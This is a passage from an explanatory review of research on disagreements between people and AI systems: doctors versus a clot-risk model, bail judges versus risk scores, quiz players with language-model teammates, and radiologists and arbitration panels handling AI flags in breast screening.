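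They also argue that overruling leaves no room for compromise, such as when PE-TER's output might lead Dr. Parker to prescribe a short course of blood thinners. This seems unfair to the view that humans should decide. Nothing in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act stops a person with the final say from taking part of the AI's advice, and Dr. Parker would be using that authority by choosing the short course. A compromise isn't automatically safer, either. A short course still carries some risk of bleeding and gives no protection once it ends, so it needs its own justification.

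They reject a compulsory second opinion partly because lung clots need prompt treatment. This seems inconsistent with their own case, in which Dr. Parker proposes no drugs. They also suggest postponing treatment as one possible response, and getting a colleague's opinion might take less time than that.

Their deeper objection is to the search for an authority. They follow the philosopher Keren in defining an authority as a source whose word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. Dr. Parker shouldn't disregard what the patient says because of PE-TER's output, or disregard the output because she is the doctor. Pozzi and colleagues would have her treat the output as one more piece of evidence. It might prompt her to repeat a test, revise her view of how serious the clot is, change the dose or refer the patient to a different specialist.

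### Evidence, weight and values

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement and say that each needs a different response. They don't specify which response fits which source, but the lung-clot case suggests the matches in the last column.

| Source of disagreement | In the lung-clot case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | PE-TER has the scan, while Dr. Parker has also seen and spoken to the patient | Give each party the other's information |
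| Weight of the evidence and risks | Both know about the earlier bleed but differ on how much it matters | Check how often similar patients bleed, or do another test |
| Values | One recommendation puts avoiding a clot first, the other avoiding a bleed | Ask the patient |

Two parties can disagree about the evidence and still prescribe the same treatment. Pozzi and colleagues think that if Dr. Parker and the AI agree that a patient has a clot but disagree about how to treat it, she has a duty to tell the patient about the clot, even if she decides not to treat it.

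They conclude that hospitals should not have a standard protocol for all disagreements with AI. They are right that no single rule about who wins would suit all three rows of the table. But without any procedure, whoever is on duty will decide in whatever way is quickest. A hospital could require staff to ask the same questions each time, starting with whether either party has a fact the other lacks.

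### Tools and teammates

How a person sees the AI may also affect whether a disagreement can be settled. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, propose that people see an AI either as an advanced tool or as something like a human teammate, and that the two views lead to different conflicts.

People who see an AI as a tool disagree with it about data and method. Suppose an office worker and a program both judge whether an email is a scam from two clues, a faked sender address and bad grammar. The worker gives the clues equal weight, and the program gives the address 80% of the weight. For an email with a faked address and perfect grammar, the worker's scam score is 0.5 and the program's is 0.8. The worker can settle the disagreement by checking how well each clue identified scams in the past. Matthews and colleagues analyze such cases with the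 Brunswik lens model, which compares the weight each judge gives a clue with the weight that clue should have.

People who see an AI as a teammate are more likely to reason in stories about characters and motives. A parole board may imagine a prisoner going home to a supportive family, or back to drug dealers he met in prison, and it can't average the two stories. People who see the AI this way may also feel that it is taking over their role or belittling their work. Matthews and colleagues think resolving this kind of conflict takes dialogue in which each side considers the other's perspective. The person also has to trust both the AI's intentions and its competence.

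Dr. Parker might ask how much weight PE-TER gave to the earlier bleed if she sees it as a tool, but she might reject its advice for reasons unrelated to the patient if she sees it as a rival. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how people will react to a disagreement than for working out who is right.

Matthews and colleagues call the whole theory preliminary. The half about tools extends a large body of research on automation fairly directly. In their own experiments, people who judged whether a figure was a threat weighed clues from an AI more or less rationally, though they underweighted some. The half about teammates is more tentative. Researchers have good evidence about what makes an AI seem human, such as its voice, but little about how this changes people's reasoning or the conflicts they have. They also have no standard questionnaire that separates trust in an AI's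 competence from trust in its intentions.

One of Matthews and colleagues' experiments gives a reason not to rely on dialogue. Participants judged whether simulated street scenes were threatening, with a robot partner that disagreed with them most of the time. Some participants could ask the robot to justify itself in a scripted dialogue, and in one condition they also heard its "inner speech", a spoken version of its reasoning. Both made the collaboration worse than a single explanation or a statement of good intentions did, although the researchers had expected them to help. They suggest that the talking made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate rather than a tool, which participants would have forgiven for being wrong.

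In *Expanding on the Impact of Humanness on One's Willingness to Trust*, a thesis that appears to cover the same experiment, Cumings (2026) investigates bias against AI as a possible cause. In a later study, participants judged the same workplace mistakes made by a human or an AI. In preliminary results, they rated the AI's mistake as more severe in only two of ten scenarios, but they wanted harsher consequences for it in eight and were less willing to work with the AI in all ten. Such a bias could explain low trust in the robot, but not why trust fell further when it talked, perhaps because the scripted answers were unconvincing.

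### What a final verdict leaves out

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that developers lose information when they force a consensus among the people who label data for AI systems or test them. Suppose all ten radiologists on a panel label one scan as cancer, but only six label a second scan that way. A majority vote records "cancer" for both, so the labels used to train a system don't show that the radiologists disagreed about the second scan. Fazelpour and Fleisher call the unjustified suppression of differing views "perspectival homogenization".

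Fazelpour and Fleisher reject the common assumption that such differences matter only for subjective questions, such as whether a joke is offensive. In one of their examples, an evaluator spots a privacy risk in an AI's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. A majority vote would discard her answer as an outlier. Developers can avoid this by collecting evaluators' reasons as well as their labels, and showing those reasons to people who disagree. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that this takes time and causes friction, and suggest limiting who sees whose views. They don't want to preserve every minority opinion, since giving outliers equal space would mislead people where there is a well-founded consensus.

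Their paper is a philosophical argument about groups of people who build AI, rather than about a doctor and a finished system, but the same point holds for a hospital. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the AI is almost four times as likely to be wrong when the two disagree as when they agree. Even a hospital that always followed this AI would therefore want to know which patients the two disagreed about.

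### Leaving a belief open while acting

A dataset can store a split vote, but Dr. Parker has to choose what to do today, and monitoring is one of the choices. She can leave a belief unsettled, such as how likely the drugs are to cause a bleed, unless the answer would change what she does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that blood thinners would lower the patient's chance of a new clot by 2.5 percentage points. PE-TER's estimate is that they would raise the chance of a serious bleed by 3 points, and Dr. Parker's is 6. If the patient considers a new clot w times as bad as a serious bleed, treatment is the better choice when

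2.5 × w > added risk of bleeding, in percentage points.

This means treating if w is above 1.2 on PE-TER's estimate, or above 2.4 on Dr. Parker's. Under either estimate, a patient who considers a clot and a bleed equally bad should go without the drugs, and one who considers a clot three times as bad should take them. The disagreement about bleeding affects the decision only when w is between 1.2 and 2.4.

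Asking the patient may therefore be the quickest way to deal with the dispute. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement with an AI, and note that agreement among experts probably increases patients' trust. The calculation gives doctors a reason to tell patients whenever the patients' preferences could decide the matter. The patient only has to judge which outcome would be worse, and can do that without knowing which estimate is better.

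If the patient's answer falls in the middle range, another test may help. In the 18-site study, doctors scanned both legs for clots at diagnosis and, if they found none, scanned them again a week later. A clot in either leg would give Dr. Parker a strong reason to treat. Waiting for another test is worthwhile only if a result could change the plan and the delay is safe.

Doctors can also choose the option that is easier to reverse, though it isn't always obvious which that is. Whether Dr. Parker starts the drugs now or waits, she can change course tomorrow, but she can't undo a fatal clot or a major bleed. Pozzi and Jongsma describe a clearer case, a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI system advises immediate admission for heart tests. The hospital can admit the patient now and discharge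 them tomorrow without anyone accepting the AI's diagnosis. But if it did this after every alert, the AI would in effect control admissions, and patients admitted on false alarms would fill the beds.

Whatever Dr. Parker chooses, she can record the disagreement and set a date to return to it. For patients with lung clots, the American guideline by Creager and colleagues (2026) recommends a check within a week of discharge and a visit within three months to discuss how long to continue blood thinners. No trial has compared follow-up intervals, so the timing is partly a matter of judgment. Dr. Parker's note could give both recommendations, her reasons for monitoring, the date of the next leg scan and the result that would make her start treatment. Without a note, someone reading the records can't tell whether a doctor kept an open mind or ignored the machine. Matthews and colleagues describe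 ignoring the machine as a common way for operators to end a conflict with automation.

One patient's recovery would not show that Dr. Parker was right, since about 97 in 100 untreated patients in the 18-site study had no new clot within 90 days. The hospital would need to compare outcomes across hundreds of such notes to learn whether its doctors or its software judge these patients better.

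## Do people overrule AI in the right cases?

Giving a person the final decision makes decisions more accurate only if the person is more likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of error are equally bad, more than half of the overrides have to be correct. If an AI is right 80% of the time and someone overrules it at random, four in five overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

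Some of the most detailed evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm, a simple points system based on facts such as age, earlier arrests and pending charges, recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and detaining the rest. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

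### Measuring overrides when half the outcomes are missing

By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. But a judge may overrule the algorithm just because they want to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference in aims and not in skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the question is how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved:

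Δ = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the same number of people with the lowest scores.

A negative Δ means that the judge's overrides helped.

Some of the 80 people with the lowest scores were in jail and had no chance to miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues can get around this problem because cases reach judges almost at random within a shift, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the defendants below a certain score see 13% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 13.5%. A straight line through these points gives 14% for a judge who releases them all, as the algorithm would have done. Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines to the data from all 62 judges for a range of scores.

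An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave almost the same result, so the judges were not simply concentrating on the most serious crimes.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen the same number of people at random. This claim is shakier because its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 97% of judges. It also relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants, give or take about 2 points, would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it did release.

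The claim that most judges did worse than the algorithm is easier to believe. The published figures imply that about 14.4% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and whom the judges released, went on to commit misconduct. A court that followed the algorithm would also have released the people whom the judges detained despite the same recommendation. For the judges to match the algorithm, about 27% of those people would have had to commit misconduct if released, nearly twice the rate among those the judges did release. A judge who noticed risks the algorithm missed could have picked out such a group, but the extrapolation suggests that most of these judges did not.

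The judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't know. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, a video call that lasted less than five minutes. They would probably never have heard, for example, that a sister had promised to drive the defendant to court. The study is therefore a fair test of how this court worked, but it provides only weak evidence about what judges could do with more time.

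### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them with certainty, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the 62 judges into a group that probably included the best and a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

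The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, sex, race and politics didn't predict who the better judges were, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Both groups used the facts the algorithm used in much the same way, but differed in how they used everything else in the report.

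The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings that did predict it, such as a note that the defendant posed a threat to others. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a judge in this group handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change measurably.

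The better judges set money bail less often and more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. This complicates the comparison because supervision may itself prevent misconduct, so some of these judges may have been better at managing risk than at predicting it.

Overrides have a mixed record in other fields too. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that hiring managers who more often overruled a test made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

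### A randomised trial with one judge

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases in which one judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that uses age and criminal history. The judge decided the other half without it. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

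Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not measurably change how often the judge was wrong. They counted it as an error to demand bail from someone who would not have been rearrested, or to release someone who was rearrested.

The algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. No group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for the difference. The judge's decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. If the two errors are equally bad, the data are inconclusive. The algorithm was not clearly better under any weighting of the two errors they tried. They also gave the same facts to Llama3, an open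 language model since surpassed by newer ones, and it too required unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

### Why both results can be true

An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still make worse recommendations if its designers set the cut-off for bail too low.

| | Given bail | Unnecessary bail | Released and rearrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
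| Algorithm, at the judge's rate | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Algorithm, at its own cut-off | 40 | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Angelova and colleagues compared the algorithm with the judge at the same release rate. In this example, the algorithm makes 20 errors on that comparison and the judge makes 24. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, and on that comparison the judge makes 24 errors and the algorithm makes 32. The algorithm would do better on the second comparison only if a rearrest were more than 2.3 times as bad as unnecessary bail.

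The one judge in the Wisconsin trial may also have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city. And the mid-Atlantic court had developed its score on its own defendants and updated it several times, whereas the Wisconsin court used the Public Safety Assessment, a score shared by courts in many counties.

A court that wants to know whether its judges should overrule an algorithm should settle the cut-off first. Otherwise, judges will often overrule the algorithm only because they consider the cut-off too harsh or too lenient, and the court will learn little from those cases about whether the judges or the algorithm are better at judging risk.

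### Who gets the blame

People also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. In June 2011, a new policy in Kentucky added a recommendation that judges not demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had each defendant's risk level, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

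Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, for whom there was no new recommendation. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

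The recommendation contained no new facts about the defendant. Albright argues that it influenced judges by changing who would take the blame. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may instead have treated the recommendation as the normal thing to do. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as a default that people are reluctant to depart from.

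Doctors have a similar reason to worry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit. In one version, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
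| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who contradicted a correct AI was therefore much more likely to lose the case than one who made the same mistake as the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 people in which the AI always found the bleed. Nearly 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had read it both before and after seeing the flag. Participants each read a summary on their own, so a real jury that had heard both sides and discussed the case might decide differently.

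These results give a radiologist a reason to act on every flag, even those the radiologist rightly believes are false, and patients then have needless tests. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output appears to give some legal protection, and it gives the hospital a record of the radiologist's independent judgment.

Fear of blame makes overrides harder to interpret. When a doctor accepts an AI's advice, researchers can't tell from a log whether the doctor found it convincing or was afraid to reject it. If fear mostly discourages doctors who are unsure, the remaining overrides may be unusually good. But they may instead come mainly from doctors who worry too little about being wrong.

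### Quiz players with AI teammates

All the bail studies except the test of Llama3 are about simple points systems. Language models also produce explanations and statements of confidence, which might help people tell right advice from wrong.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people overrule AI in the right cases, using 24 matches of a team quiz with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team picked two agents. On the questions relevant here, the players agreed on an answer among themselves, then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

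| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| Always picking the agent that was right, if either was | 77.5% |
| Final answer | 81.4% |

The players chose well, keeping 98% of their correct answers and usually adopting an agent's correct answer when they lacked one. Gor and colleagues put under-reliance at 3.7% of opportunities and over-reliance at 1.5%. The players did far better than people in Berger and colleagues' comparison, where only 34% of those who started out wrong ended up right after correct advice. One likely reason is that a quiz player who can't remember a name may recognise it on seeing it. Recognition doesn't help a bail judge predict whether a defendant will miss court. The players also had no answer, or little confidence in one, about half the time, so they often had little or nothing to lose by accepting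 the agent's.

The agents' stated confidence was of almost no use. When teams relied on it to choose, they were right 52.3% of the time. They did this in only 2.2% of decisions, so the exact figure is uncertain. Agents could also be confident and wrong. In a part of the game where they could interrupt a question, one answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Different people had built the agents, so one agent's 90% might not be comparable with another's 80%.

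Explanations were more useful, but players judged them partly by the wrong features. They tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were better signs that the answer was correct.

Players did worst when an AI shared their mistake. If one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 60.7% of the time. This is the "false confirmation" that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe in medicine. Adding a second AI can therefore make a person's error harder to correct, even when one of the two is right.

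The players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 87.5% by the end. The players got quick feedback on their choices, whereas a bail judge gets none about defendants who are kept in jail. The question writers had also targeted known weaknesses of AI, so people may have less to contribute on ordinary questions, especially when they work with today's stronger models.

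### When the AI misses a cancer

Radiologists are experts too, but an experiment with mammograms had much worse results. It used commercial image-reading software rather than a language model. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with AI six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

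Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader detected 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these scans when using AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, so a lack of training in mammography does not explain the drop in detection.

On the 14 normal cases that the software had wrongly marked, however, readers did better with AI than without it. The median reader correctly cleared 39% of them with AI, but only 21% without. One reason may be that low suspicion scores reassured readers. In one case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal scan on their own, but only two did after the software put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35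 and 10 out of 100.

The readers could therefore reject a visible mark but were much worse at noticing that a mark was missing. Override counts miss this second kind of error. If a reader would have found a cancer alone but passes the scan because the software marked nothing, the reader never knows there was a disagreement, and the log shows two matching answers. German radiologists who work with the safety net avoid this problem because they read each scan before any alert appears.

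The study is small, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that it used one company's software and readers with little experience of AI. Because nearly half the cases contained an AI error, the study also can't show whether AI helps or harms overall. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that another study, published in the same journal a week later, found that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast specialists. Both results can be true if the software helps readers find more cancers than it causes them to miss.

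The drop is unsurprising given an earlier experiment described in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). In that experiment, wrong ratings presented as an AI's sharply reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of expertise.

### Research that makes a wrong answer look right

A person who doubts an AI's answer can try to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well this works with 106 British freelancers who were mostly not experts in the subjects. Each answered 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants went through the following steps:

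1. They stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
4. They gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on about 74%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4, but it did not help. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

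Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

People who look for evidence against an AI's answer and find none should become somewhat more confident in it. Suppose a search exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should move up to about 83%, even when the answer is wrong. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to 50%, because it should drop to zero for those the search exposes. In the experiment it rose, so participants were either missing contradictions or giving too much weight to evidence that agreed with the AI. Some may also have started out too doubtful and gradually learned that the AI was usually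 right.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were more often wrong, perhaps because harder questions needed longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that people succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. The quiz players may have done much the same. This works well as long as people can tell which answers they know, but it doesn't require them to spot an AI's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be on such questions.

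Most participants had no training in law or surgery, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A surgeon would probably check a surgical answer better. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it might also give people more reason to expect it to be right and stop looking for contradictions.

### What would settle the matter

None of these studies shows how well the staff of a given hospital or court overrule its AI. To find out, the organisation needs to log each override, its outcome and the reason the person gave at the time. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that "the patient told me something that isn't in the record" could be a much better reason than "this looks wrong to me", provided the extra fact is relevant.

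An organisation still can't learn from a log what would have happened if the person had not overruled the AI. To find out, it would have to limit the power to override in randomly chosen cases. Such an experiment is easiest to defend when limiting overrides spares people harm. In the mid-Atlantic court, judges could first record whom they would detain against the algorithm's recommendation, and the court could then release a random half of those people. The experiment could exclude anyone charged with a serious violent crime.

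The court handled about 11,000 cases a year, and judges detained about 10% of defendants against a release recommendation. If the court excluded nobody, the experiment would release about 550 of these people a year, enough to estimate their misconduct rate to within about 3 or 4 percentage points. A rate near 14% would mean the judges were detaining people no more dangerous than the low-risk defendants they released. A rate well above 27% would mean their overrides were protecting the public better than the algorithm could.

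Hospitals can't ethically withhold treatment to test a doctor's judgment, but they could give an extra ultrasound to a random sample of women whose alerts a radiologist has rejected. They could also require a colleague's approval for overrides in randomly chosen weeks and compare the results with other weeks. If only some people override the AI well, as in the bail study, the hospital could let them do so freely and ask the others to get a second opinion. It would first need a long record for each person, because even hundreds of cases per judge weren't enough for Angelova and colleagues to reliably identify which judges overrode well.

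## What happens when disagreements go to arbitration: evidence from breast screening

A person who wrongly overrules an AI may do less harm if someone else has to make the final decision. Breast screening is the best place to test this, because screening programmes already have a routine for disagreements between human readers. In Britain, two trained readers judge each mammogram. If they disagree, it goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides whether to call the woman back for tests. Some centres also arbitrate mammograms that both readers found suspicious.

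Researchers can also find out, eventually, who was right. British women return for screening every three years, so researchers can count the cancers that appear between visits, called interval cancers, and those found at the next visit, then check who had flagged the original scan.

### An AI as the second reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) re-examined scans from 50,000 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision on each scan and combined it with a second opinion from either the original second reader or an AI system made by Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then made new decisions on the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every scan that either reader had flagged. The software could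 not process 8.7% of the scans, such as those of women with implants, which left 45,602 women.

| | Two human readers | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Human readings before arbitration | 91,204 | 45,602 |
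| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The figures in the first two rows look low because they count every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible on the scan.

Using the AI raised the share of cancers flagged before arbitration by almost ten points. Only 1.2 points of that gain remained after arbitration, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The panels also removed the AI's extra false alarms. The AI arrangement therefore passed the study's main test, to be no more than 5 points worse than two human readers on either measure. A hospital short of radiologists could call that a success, but the AI did not lead to the earlier diagnoses that its performance before arbitration had suggested it might.

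Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same software on 115,973 women at five screening services. They estimated that replacing the second reader with the software would raise cancer detection by 17.7%, but this estimate included no new human arbitration. In London, the gain was 17% before arbitration and only 2.5% after it. A simulation that leaves out the arbitrators can therefore greatly overstate a programme's gain.

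It can also overstate the saving in work. In Kelly and colleagues' study, human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. If an arbitration reading takes five times as long as an ordinary one, total reading time falls by 32%. Warren and colleagues make the same assumption and report a saving of 40%, though the counts in the table above give about a third. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration, so the AI may save one group's time but take up more of another's. Local rules also affect how much arbitration increases. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other.

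### What the arbitrators dismissed

Warren and colleagues' data also show which of the AI's flags the panels rejected. The totals in the first two rows are approximate.

| What happened to the woman | AI flags | Dismissed by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Readers found her cancer at that screening | 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Her cancer came to light later | 105 | 80 (76%) |
| She had no cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

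The panels nearly always accepted the AI's flag when human readers had found the cancer at the time. When the cancer was found only later, the panels dismissed the flag about as often as they dismissed a false alarm.

The likely reason is that arbitrators confirm what they can see. The panel recalls the woman if the AI marks something people can recognise once shown it, but if the AI marks a sign they don't recognise, the panel sees a normal breast with a box drawn on it, just as it would with a false alarm. Most of what an AI could add to human readers is finding signs that people overlook, so human arbitration tends to remove the AI's main advantage along with its mistakes. The tie-break formula assumes that everyone's errors are independent, but these panels tended to miss what the first reader had missed.

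Some of the 93 dismissed flags on women with cancer were in the wrong place. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. The AI had marked a cancer in 48 of them and only healthy tissue in the other 36. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, found a similar pattern with another system, which marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. A panel that dismisses a box on healthy tissue has judged the box correctly, even if the woman turns out to have cancer elsewhere.

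The London panels also had a hard job because the women in 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations had no cancer, and the software showed its boxes without scores, so it marked barely suspicious and highly suspicious spots the same way. Recalling all 2,400 women whose AI flags the panels dismissed would have found at most 93 cancers, or one for every 26 recalls, compared with one for every five under the AI arrangement as it stood.

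Cancers can also be missed when an AI filters human decisions. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI system to 2,257 scans that human readers had recalled. At a low cut-off, the AI would have prevented 30% of the needless recalls, but the share of cancers caught would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%.

### Flags that only the AI raised

Arbitrators may behave differently when a real patient is waiting for the result. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, which used AI in live screening of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Two people read each scan in the usual way without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall and the AI disagreed, the scan went to an extra review.

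This happened 1,345 times. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of those 55 had cancer. Routine reading had found cancer in another 106 women. Arbitrators in the ordinary process had already decided against recalling four of the 11, and the AI's flag led the reviewers to reverse those decisions.

The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. They were not necessarily careless, since an old scar takes only seconds to recognise. But de Vries and colleagues don't yet have the three-year follow-up that would show how many of the 1,290 women the reviewers did not recall had cancer.

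In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the scans of 54,991 women, and a flag from any of the three sent the scan to a consensus discussion (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*). The trial allows a comparison between the AI's flags and the radiologists' flags.

| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
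|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI alone. But the women it recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those it recalled after a radiologist's flag. They were about four times as likely to have invasive cancer (13% against 3.07%), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

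The difference in recall rates therefore looks unjustified. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. Dembrower and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, suggest that radiologists may rely less on the software than on a colleague, but also that the AI may have flagged signs less obvious to them.

The number of cancers the panel missed this way is harder to estimate, because the 22% is an average for the 86 women who worried the panel most, and the women it would have recalled next would probably have had a lower risk. If the panel had recalled 14.2% of the AI's flags too, and the 181 extra women had cancer as often as those recalled on one radiologist's flag, it would have found about six more cancers.

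Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues' German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), gives some idea of what happens when a panel recalls more of these women. The AI's flags raised the number of scans sent to a consensus conference from 1,403 to 2,264. Recalls rose from 689 to 838 and cancers found from 105 to 115.

| AI-only flags | Flags | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
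|---|---|---|---|---|
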